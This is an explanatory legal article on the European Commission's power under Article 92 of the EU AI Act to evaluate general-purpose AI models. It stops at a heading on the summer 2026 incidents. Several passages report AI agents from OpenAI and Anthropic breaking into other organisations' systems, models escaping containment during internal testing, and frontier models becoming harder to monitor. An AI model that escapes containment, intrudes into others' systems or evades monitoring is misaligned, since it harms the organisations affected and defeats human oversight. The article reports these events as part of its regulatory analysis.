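# The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act

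## The rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

Article 92 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. These are large models, such as those inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that many different products run on. The Commission may test a model itself or appoint outside experts to test it, and it may require the company behind the model to give the testers access. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, no Commission decision requiring such access was publicly known.

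The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains two largely separate sets of rules. The larger set covers AI systems, which are finished products such as software that screens job applicants, and national authorities enforce most of it. The other set, Chapter V, covers the models those products are built on, and the Commission is its only supervisor. According to *Recital 162*, lawmakers chose this arrangement to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Many products are built on the same few models, so 27 national regulators would otherwise be examining the same ones.

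### The basic terms

*Article 3* of the Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer brings the model to market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

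That definition contains no number, so the European Commission uses a working test from its guidelines. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers written in the computer's version of scientific notation. The total roughly measures how much computing went into the training.

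The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to these capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. For example, a model that could guide unskilled attackers in breaking into hospital networks would pose such a risk.

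Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is classed as having systemic risk if a technical assessment finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are measured against the most advanced current models, so the standard changes as models improve. To give regulators a fixed test, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computation passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's working threshold for a general-purpose model. In an early set of questions and answers, the Commission cited an estimate that training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros.

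The threshold measures how much computing a developer used, as a proxy for the model's ability, but better algorithms can achieve the same ability with less computing. The drafters foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and the Commission is reviewing it.

A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A developer that gives its model away can also be a provider. A developer based outside the EU, for example in California or China, comes under the same rules as a French one if it supplies its model on the EU market.

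The Act switches between "the AI Office" and "the Commission", sometimes within one article. The Office is part of the Commission, and the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and requires every reference to the Office to be read as a reference to the Commission. So when one paragraph of Article 92 provides that the AI Office may evaluate a model and another that the Commission may request access to it, the Commission holds both powers. AI Office staff do the work, but their acts are legally those of the Commission.

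In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It widened the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, including those whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. These powers, which include on-site inspections and have their own procedural rules, concern products rather than models. The amendment did not change the Commission's exclusive competence over models or the wording of Article 92.

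### What providers owe

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office on request. They must also give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers that publicly release a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. All providers must also cooperate with the Commission.

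Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, according to *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a reference website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

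### The provider's tests and the Commission's tests

Article 3 defines 70 terms, but not "evaluation". In ordinary technical use, evaluating a model means examining it systematically to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give the model several hundred programming problems and count the correct solutions, or ask for help with a dangerous task in many phrasings and record how often the model refuses. Some evaluations also examine the model's internal workings.

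Articles 55 and 92 both concern evaluation in this sense, and the same test could appear under either, but they differ in who is responsible for it. Under Article 55, the provider must test its own model. It chooses the methods, within the standard the Act sets, and writes up the results. The evaluation is still the provider's if it hires an outside firm to do some of the testing. Under Article 92, the Commission decides what to examine and who examines it, and the provider gives access.

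The Article 55 duty also applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it applies whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models without systemic risk to check compliance, but it does not have to test any particular model, and providers do not have to pass a Commission evaluation before release.

The Commission would probably start with the provider's own evaluations. Their results belong in the technical documentation, which the Commission can demand, and it can ask about internal testing before it asks for access to the model. Article 92 lets the Commission check these results by testing the model. An honest report may still omit the relevant test or describe an older version of the model, and running the test would resolve this better than requesting more documents.

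### The sequence from Article 88 to Article 94

Article 92 is one of seven articles on the supervision of model providers. The articles roughly follow the order in which a case might develop.

- Article 88 settles who is in charge. In activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a reprint of the provision, the Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and must entrust the work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which police products, may ask the Commission to use its powers where they need this for their own tasks.
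- Article 89 covers monitoring. The AI Office follows whether providers comply, and downstream providers, the firms that build a model into their own AI systems, may lodge complaints. The Future of Life Institute considers these firms especially well placed to notice trouble, since they hold documentation on the model and know its behaviour better than an average user does.
- Article 90 covers alerts. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue a qualified alert, a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.
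- Article 91 covers requests for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The answer comes as documents and explanations, without access to the model.
- Article 92 covers evaluation, with access to the model.
- Article 93 covers measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
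- Article 94 covers procedural rights. As Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* sets out, model providers enjoy the rights that Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, already gives to other businesses.

The power to fine stands apart from this group, in Article 101.

Most of these steps are optional. The Commission must request information before it evaluates a model for compliance, but not before it investigates systemic risk. It may demand measures to reduce a systemic risk where an Article 92 evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern". On that wording, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before ordering mitigation, even if it had already received a qualified alert or seen a worrying news report.

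The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before a request for information, before a request for access, and again before measures.

### Article 92 paragraph by paragraph

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, has seven short paragraphs. The "Board" in the first paragraph is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

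| Paragraph | Content in plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | After consulting the Board, the AI Office may evaluate a model, either to check the provider's compliance where information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class. |
| 2 | The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel. They must meet the criteria in Article 68(2). |
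| 3 | The Commission may request access to the model through APIs (channels through which outside software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs) or through further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code. |
| 4 | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for giving access, and the fines for failing to give it. |
| 5 | The provider or its representative must supply what the Commission requests. For a company, the people with legal authority to represent it must provide the access. |
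| 6 | The Commission must adopt implementing acts with detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations, including how it involves and selects independent experts. |
| 7 | Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. |

The word "request" in paragraph 3 understates the provider's obligation, since paragraph 5 requires the provider to comply and paragraph 4 refers to fines. Paragraph 5 begins by obliging the provider to "supply the information requested", although Article 92 is about access. The phrase seems to have been copied from Article 91, where it fits. The mistake probably does no harm, because the next sentence refers to access.

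### From the Act to the Implementing Regulation

Paragraph 3 names APIs and source code but otherwise refers only to "further appropriate technical means and tools". That wording alone would give a company little idea of what it might have to hand over if it received a request. Paragraph 6 therefore leaves the details to an implementing act, a lower-ranking EU law that the Commission adopts after a committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion.

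The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took public feedback until 9 April. In *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS summarised the draft and alerted providers to the breadth of the access, which already included model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and hosting infrastructure. The draft gave a provider at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in a case that might end in a fine, and the final text raised this minimum to 21 days.

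That final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. Its rules on evaluations, in Articles 2 to 4, set out what a decision requesting access must specify, how the Commission judges an expert's independence, and how it selects experts. Most of the remaining articles deal with proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission says in the first recital that legal certainty and proportionality require it to specify the means, components and conditions of access.

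Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, before either the Commission's power to evaluate models or the detailed rules for that power took effect. The Act gave providers a year before the Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission's powers, including the one in Article 92, began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that morning. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute.

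The Implementing Regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July and entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 10 August. For eight days, from 2 to 9 August, the Commission therefore had the power to evaluate models before the detailed rules required by paragraph 6 were in force. Article 92 does not expressly suspend the power until then, but a provider facing a demand for access in that period could have argued that the conditions for an evaluation did not yet exist. The question seems to have stayed theoretical, since providers could already read the final text and no request from those eight days has become public.

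## When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92(1) gives two grounds for evaluating a model, and either is enough. In the European Commission's official text, the AI Office may carry out an evaluation:

- under point (a), "to assess compliance of the provider with obligations under this Regulation", if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient; or
- under point (b), to investigate the systemic risks at EU level of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

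Ground (a) concerns the provider's conduct and covers every general-purpose model, while ground (b) concerns the dangers of the model itself and covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach to use ground (b). A company that has done everything the Act requires might still have to give the Commission access to its model, because even good testing can miss a danger.

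Only ground (a) requires an earlier attempt to settle the matter on paper, but under both the Commission must consult the Board.

### When information is insufficient

The Act does not define "insufficient" information, and neither does the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, whose chapter on evaluations covers only access and experts. The meaning has to come from the wording of Articles 91 and 92.

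On the wording of ground (a), the Commission must send a request first, because the ground refers to information gathered under Article 91, which covers formal requests. Under that article, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to supply and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Documents that a provider volunteers to the AI Office are not gathered through this procedure, and neither are serious incident reports under Article 55. If the Commission began a compliance evaluation on the basis of such documents alone, the provider could object that it had never received a formal request.

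The Commission might try to get round this by arguing that anything it learns in the optional structured dialogue, which Article 91 provides for before a request, counts as Article 91 information. The argument looks weak, because the dialogue comes with no deadline or warning of fines, and Article 91 describes it as a preliminary to the request.

A provider's answer can be accurate and complete but still insufficient under Article 92. Article 91 reserves the words "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" for answers that can lead to a fine, while the test in Article 92 is whether the information is sufficient to assess compliance. Suppose the Commission asks how a provider tested its model for help with cyberattacks. The provider sends every report it has, and all of them are accurate, but the testers studied the model on its own and the provider now sells it with tools that let it run programs.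 The Commission therefore cannot tell from the reports whether the testing met the Act's standard.

An unanswered request must count as well. Otherwise a provider could prevent an evaluation by ignoring its post.

It is less clear whether the Commission may evaluate a model when the provider's answer is complete but the Commission does not believe it. The sensible reading is that it may if it can give a written reason for its doubt, for example that outside researchers failed to reproduce the provider's results or that users saw behaviour the documentation rules out. If distrust alone were enough, the condition would have no effect, because the Commission could always declare itself unconvinced. But some distrust must count, or a provider could avoid testing by writing a confident report. Article 92(4) supports this reading, since any request for access must state its reasons.

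Some critics want the Commission to verify providers' claims more routinely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. Ground (a) allows such checks only after a request for information, and it would not support a programme of random compliance tests on providers whose answers raised no doubts.

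The case for testing a model is strongest when no document could settle the question. A provider can describe its safeguards in detail, but the Commission can't tell from the description whether they would hold against an attack that the provider's own testers never tried. Access to the model would not help the Commission check some other duties, such as publishing a summary of training content, which it can verify on the provider's website.

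The Act does not require the Commission to ask every possible question before it evaluates a model. If it did, a provider could delay an evaluation for years by giving a little more information in each reply. A provider might still argue that the Commission should have sent a second request for information before seeking access to the model. Article 91 allows requests for "any additional information" needed to assess compliance and sets no limit on their number. EU authorities must also act proportionately, which roughly means choosing the least burdensome measure that works, so the Commission should probably ask for a missing table if that alone would answer its question.

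### What a qualified alert adds

Ground (b) mentions only one trigger, a qualified alert from the scientific panel, and the words "in particular" make it an example. The lawmakers could have required an alert by writing a condition, as they did in ground (a) with "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". The Commission can therefore also start an evaluation based on a serious incident report, a complaint by a firm that builds on the model, a newspaper article or its own monitoring.

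The procedure for alerts comes partly from Article 90 and partly from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which set up the panel. Members may prepare an alert without a request from the Commission. At least a simple majority of members must then support it, which means 31 people on a panel of 60. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for votes in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If the panel used this method for alerts, an alert could pass with fewer than 31 people actively voting yes.

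An alert must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider, according to the copy of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The panel sends it through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. The Office may ask for more information during that time, and the alert then does not count as complete until the answer arrives.

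The AI Office can then close the alert or, after informing the Board, request information, evaluate the model or move towards measures against the provider. The Commission must decide within a short time, but it does not have to investigate, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. *Recital 163* describes alerts as ones that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals explain a law without creating duties. The 2025 regulation does not require the Commission to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for information from a provider.

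That request is easier for the panel to make. The member in charge of a task needs the backing of one third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, and must explain why the task cannot go ahead without the information. The AI Office then decides, again within two weeks, whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Since the Commission would send the resulting questions under Article 91, an inadequate answer could help to establish ground (a). The panel can therefore contribute to an evaluation on either ground, but it cannot order one.

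Ground (b) refers only to alerts that warn of a concrete risk at EU level. An alert that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class leads more naturally to a decision on classification. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions this possibility.

The panel can warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but ground (b) covers only models with systemic risk. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could evaluate a model outside that class immediately after an alert. Article 90 lets the Commission respond to an alert by using its supervisory powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". On a broad reading, this might be a separate ground for an evaluation. On a more cautious reading, each power keeps its own conditions, so the Commission would first have to place the model in the systemic-risk class, or send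 a request for information and proceed under ground (a). The cautious reading seems better, because otherwise an alert could remove a limit that Article 92 expressly sets.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission expected to rely heavily on alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models during the year before its own powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), so nobody could raise an alert for about the first ten months of that period.

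The same account, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no alert since then, but it does record that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. So far, the experts seem to have had more influence by drafting questions than through their formal power to issue alerts.

### Consulting the Board

The AI Office may evaluate a model only "after consulting the Board". This duty applies to both grounds for evaluation. It goes further than the duty to inform the Board after an alert, because the Commission has to ask for the member states' views before making a final decision. The Commission may go ahead even if most of them object.

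Member states could have blocked the Implementing Regulation through a negative opinion from the committee on which their representatives sat, but they have no such veto over the evaluation of a particular model. A government that wanted to shield a national company could argue its case in the Board but could not stop the Commission. The Commission still should not skip consulting the Board, because the EU courts can annul an act adopted without a legally required consultation.

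Article 92 does not specify how long the consultation must last, what the Board must receive or whether the Board must meet. The Board met on 18 November 2026, and Uuk's summary of that meeting mentions no planned evaluation. He reports that the next meeting is due in early March 2027. If the Commission urgently wanted to test a model in January, it would have to consult the Board in writing or arrange an extra meeting. Nothing in Article 92 seems to prevent either.

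### The structured dialogue

The AI Office could make its request for access more precise by first holding a structured dialogue with the provider. An evaluator who knows which tests the provider has run, and on which versions of the model, can avoid repeating them and ask for the version that matters. The provider can propose a less intrusive way of answering the Commission's question, or offer access voluntarily. But it also learns what the Commission is worried about before the testing starts. If officials feared that the provider would fix or hide problems in the meantime, they could skip the dialogue, because Article 92(7) makes it optional. A provider has no right to a dialogue and could not challenge an evaluation merely because none took place.

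Informal contact can also take the place of a request. In August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some providers had received no questions about security because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not specify whether these were structured dialogues in the legal sense. Either way, if the Commission had only talked to a provider, it would still need to take one formal step before it could evaluate the provider's model under ground (a).

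### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He says the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the letters as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

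The title may have a technical meaning. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for failing to answer it. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act does not make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar escalation in which the Commission can send a new request to a company that does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer.

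The August letters covered safety and security, and copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

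Other reports do not distinguish between the two groups. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. If Euractiv's account is right, most of them may have had to answer questions only about copyright. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

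The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. At the end of July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a report carried by Euronext.

On 9 October Virkkunen addressed a special meeting of the scientific panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports her as saying that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", without naming any company. She also said that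 the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Those steps could include an evaluation, though she did not announce one in that passage.

By late November, the European Commission was asking more specific questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

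These letters complete the first step towards ground (a) for the providers that received them, at least on the subjects they cover. A provider that has had to explain its security measures can no longer object that the Commission never asked about them. But a letter about copyright would be a poor basis for testing whether a model can write malicious software, because ground (a) applies only where the information gathered is insufficient to assess the duty in question. The companies that Virkkunen spared in August because of their close dialogue with the Commission have not reached this first step, unless they have received a request since.

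The letters do not establish that any answer was insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin, reports that the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. That explains the requests but does not satisfy ground (a), which depends on the answers to them. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing those answers, and a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said that it had "only sent requests for information".

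Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies might open in December or January. Such proceedings can end in a fine and are separate from an evaluation. The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so an evaluation could come earlier or later, or the Commission could decide it doesn't need one.

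### Three cases

In the first example, a small company has a modest language model, has published no summary of its training data, and has only two pages of technical documentation. The Commission cannot use ground (b), because the model does not carry systemic risk. It could in principle use ground (a) once it has sent a request for information, but it may have little reason to. If the company admits that it never wrote the required documentation, the Commission has enough information to show a breach and can order the company to comply or start proceedings for a fine. Testing the model would make sense only if compliance depended on how the model works or behaves, for example if the two pages made claims about it that looked false.

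Suppose that a model in the systemic-risk class is already on the EU market and its documentation is complete. It then helps an attacker shut down a hospital network, which its provider's reports had rated as very unlikely. The Commission could rely on ground (b) at once. It would have to consult the Board and give reasons in its request for access, but the incident would supply those reasons. It would not need a prior request for information, an alert or evidence that the provider had broken a rule. Ground (a) would take longer, because the Commission would first have to ask the provider for an explanation and find the answer insufficient.

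The Commission might still prefer to request information first, because requests take fewer resources than an evaluation and the answers could show the testers where to look. It has done so with OpenAI and Anthropic, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the models in those cases, which escaped during internal testing. If the Act does cover them, and they belong to the systemic-risk class, the Commission chose to send requests first but did not have to. Virkkunen's remarks in June, as reported by Agence Europe, fit this order. She said that from August, information requests "and, where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory.

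The AI Office, like anyone else, can download the weights of an openly released model. It can run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and study the result without asking the provider for anything. What else the Commission may demand depends on whether the model has systemic risk and how it is licensed. If the model has no systemic risk and its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, the provider does not have to give the Commission technical documentation. A compliance evaluation under ground (a) could then cover little more than copyright, the training summary and the duty to cooperate. If the model has systemic risk, the exemption does not apply and the Commission can use both grounds.

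The Commission might still need Article 92 for whatever the developer has kept back, such as the training code, an unreleased version or the filters on its own hosted service. It is less clear whether officials must consult the Board before testing a model they have downloaded. Paragraph 1 requires consultation for evaluations, whether or not the Commission asks for access, so on a strict reading they must. However, under Article 89 the AI Office also monitors providers, and it would be odd if its staff had to consult 27 governments before running tests that any member of the public could run. The Commission could probably treat initial tests as monitoring and consult the Board once it planned a full evaluation whose results it meant to use against the provider.

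## Which models the power reaches

Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" without specifying when in its development a model becomes subject to this power. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu links the phrase to the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that anyone can download is plainly on the market, but most of the harder cases depend on when a model reaches it.

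Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July changes marked, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market. It defines "making available" as supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. To place a model on the market, a developer therefore has to supply it to somebody in the EU as part of its business.

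The Act has a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a product in the EU. But the Act defines that term only for AI systems, not for models. If a developer only uses a model itself, it is not obvious that the model has been supplied to anyone, and much of the argument about unreleased models comes from this gap.

### Public releases and selected partners

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API or a cloud service, uploading it for download, and building it into a chatbot on a website or in a mobile app. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

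Under any of these examples, the power applies to a publicly released model from the day it becomes available in the EU. If a company launches a model in the United States first and blocks European users, the power does not yet apply to that model.

A model released only to selected partners can also be on the market. The definition does not require a public launch or a minimum number of customers. One of the Commission's examples is a model copied onto a customer's own infrastructure. A developer that lets a single bank in Frankfurt use an unannounced model has probably placed it on the EU market, even if the bank pays nothing.

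If all the partners are outside the EU, the model is not yet on the EU market. If one of them then builds it into a product and sells the product in France, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market too. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the partner becomes the provider. The Commission might then request access from a company that only uses the model through an API and cannot hand over the weights.

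The guidelines do not address outside safety testers. A developer that hires a Berlin firm to attack its model before launch gives someone in the EU access to it, but the firm works for the developer and does not use the model for its own business. It seems better to treat this as testing than as supply. Otherwise a developer could delay coming under the Act by not hiring outside testers.

### Models used only inside the company

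Recital 97 is the Act's main statement on internal use. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. This includes cases where the developer builds the model into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. The obligations should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

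In its guidelines, the Commission turns this exception into a rule that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affects people's rights in the EU. This rule is open to challenge because the definition of placing on the market requires the developer to supply the model, and the exception comes from a recital, which cannot widen an article.

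On the Commission's reading, the Act does not cover a developer that uses an unreleased model to summarise its own meetings. It does cover the developer if it uses the model to screen job applicants at its Dublin office, because that use affects the applicants' rights. The position is much less clear if the model writes most of the code for the company's commercial chatbot. The company could write that code more slowly without the model, and the guidelines do not explain how much a product must depend on an internal process before that process counts as essential.

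Straight after the exception for internal use, the recital adds that the most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). "Always" could therefore mean that the exception does not protect these models. But the "relevant" obligations may be only those that begin when a model is placed on the market, and the next sentence again excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models deployed internally.

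*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies to a general-purpose model once somebody puts into service a system, even an internal one, that contains it. Since putting into service covers a company's own use in the EU, an assistant used by staff in Paris could bring an unreleased model under the Act. This argument would fail if only staff in San Francisco used the assistant.

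### From pre-training to retirement

In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns general abilities from a great amount of data. It treats everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same life cycle and not as the creation of a new model.

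This matters for a training checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A checkpoint counts as part of an unreleased model only until the provider releases a version of that model. The same is true of a planned update or a version without safeguards. A new pre-training run starts a new model, even if the company sells the result under a similar name. Outsiders often cannot tell which products share a pre-training run, so the Commission may have to ask before it knows whether it can demand access to an unreleased version.

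A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, a duty that can start before training does. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the large run begins. The Commission could therefore know about a model months before its release. The guidelines are less helpful on other duties during development. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify how obligations apply in that phase, but that the firm found no significant explanation.

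The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, also covers events after release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it and committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. A company may apply these measures to a model still in testing, but signing the Code cannot bring a model within Article 92 if the Act does not apply to it.

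A withdrawn model still counts as placed on the market, because the definition refers to the first time the provider made it available. The Commission told Soares that providers' risk duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". After retirement, the Commission could still use ground (a) to check whether the provider had complied earlier. Ground (b) would be harder to justify if nobody could use the model any more, but copies may survive on customers' servers or with people who stole them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that providers can answer regulators by saying they have shut one model down and moved to another. If the two shared a pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as the same model, and the provider would gain little from this answer.

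For models that were on the market before August 2025, the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to the whole life cycle. The broad idea of a model helps providers in this case, because an update finished this year could get the later deadline if the original model came out in June 2025.

Until that deadline, the Commission has little to examine in these older models under ground (a). Ground (b) does not depend on a breach, so the Commission could argue that it may already investigate their systemic risks. A provider might reply that giving access under Article 92 is itself one of the "obligations laid down in this Regulation" that it has until 2027 to meet. The wording supports the provider's reading, but the purpose of the delay supports the Commission's, since a company may need two years to reconstruct old documentation but not to provide access through an API.

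If another company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. According to the guidelines, few modifications are currently that large. A firm that lightly adapts a model for legal work would not normally become a provider, so the Commission would have to seek access from the original developer.

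A provider can also argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class and so falls outside ground (b). It has to show that the model does not match the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, it can still evaluate the model under ground (a).

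### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2 contains two exclusions, which press reports sometimes confuse. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts AI systems or models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* interprets this narrowly, as covering only models that a provider trains and uses internally for research and nothing else. A university's experimental model might qualify, but a model that a company is testing in the hope of selling it would not, because research is not its sole purpose.

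Article 2(8), which matters more to companies, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they are on the market or in service. Apollo Research takes this to include pre-training and the later training that improves the base model. The Commission includes the same phases in a model's life cycle.

The two views are compatible if providers' duties begin when a model is placed on the market but also cover earlier work on it. A provider that releases a model must document its training, and the Commission may check that documentation, although it could not have supervised the training. The duty to notify fits this reading less well because it applies before the model is placed on the market.

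Article 2(8) ends by stating that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Act can apply to such tests. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), an earlier marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. An example would be a hospital trying out triage software on real patients.

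That definition fits an escaped model badly because it refers to systems, and to tests that somebody has deliberately set up outside the laboratory. Even if an escape counted as real-world testing, this would only remove the exclusion. The Commission would still have to show that the model was on the market, or that another provision brought it under the Act.

### The incidents of summer 2026

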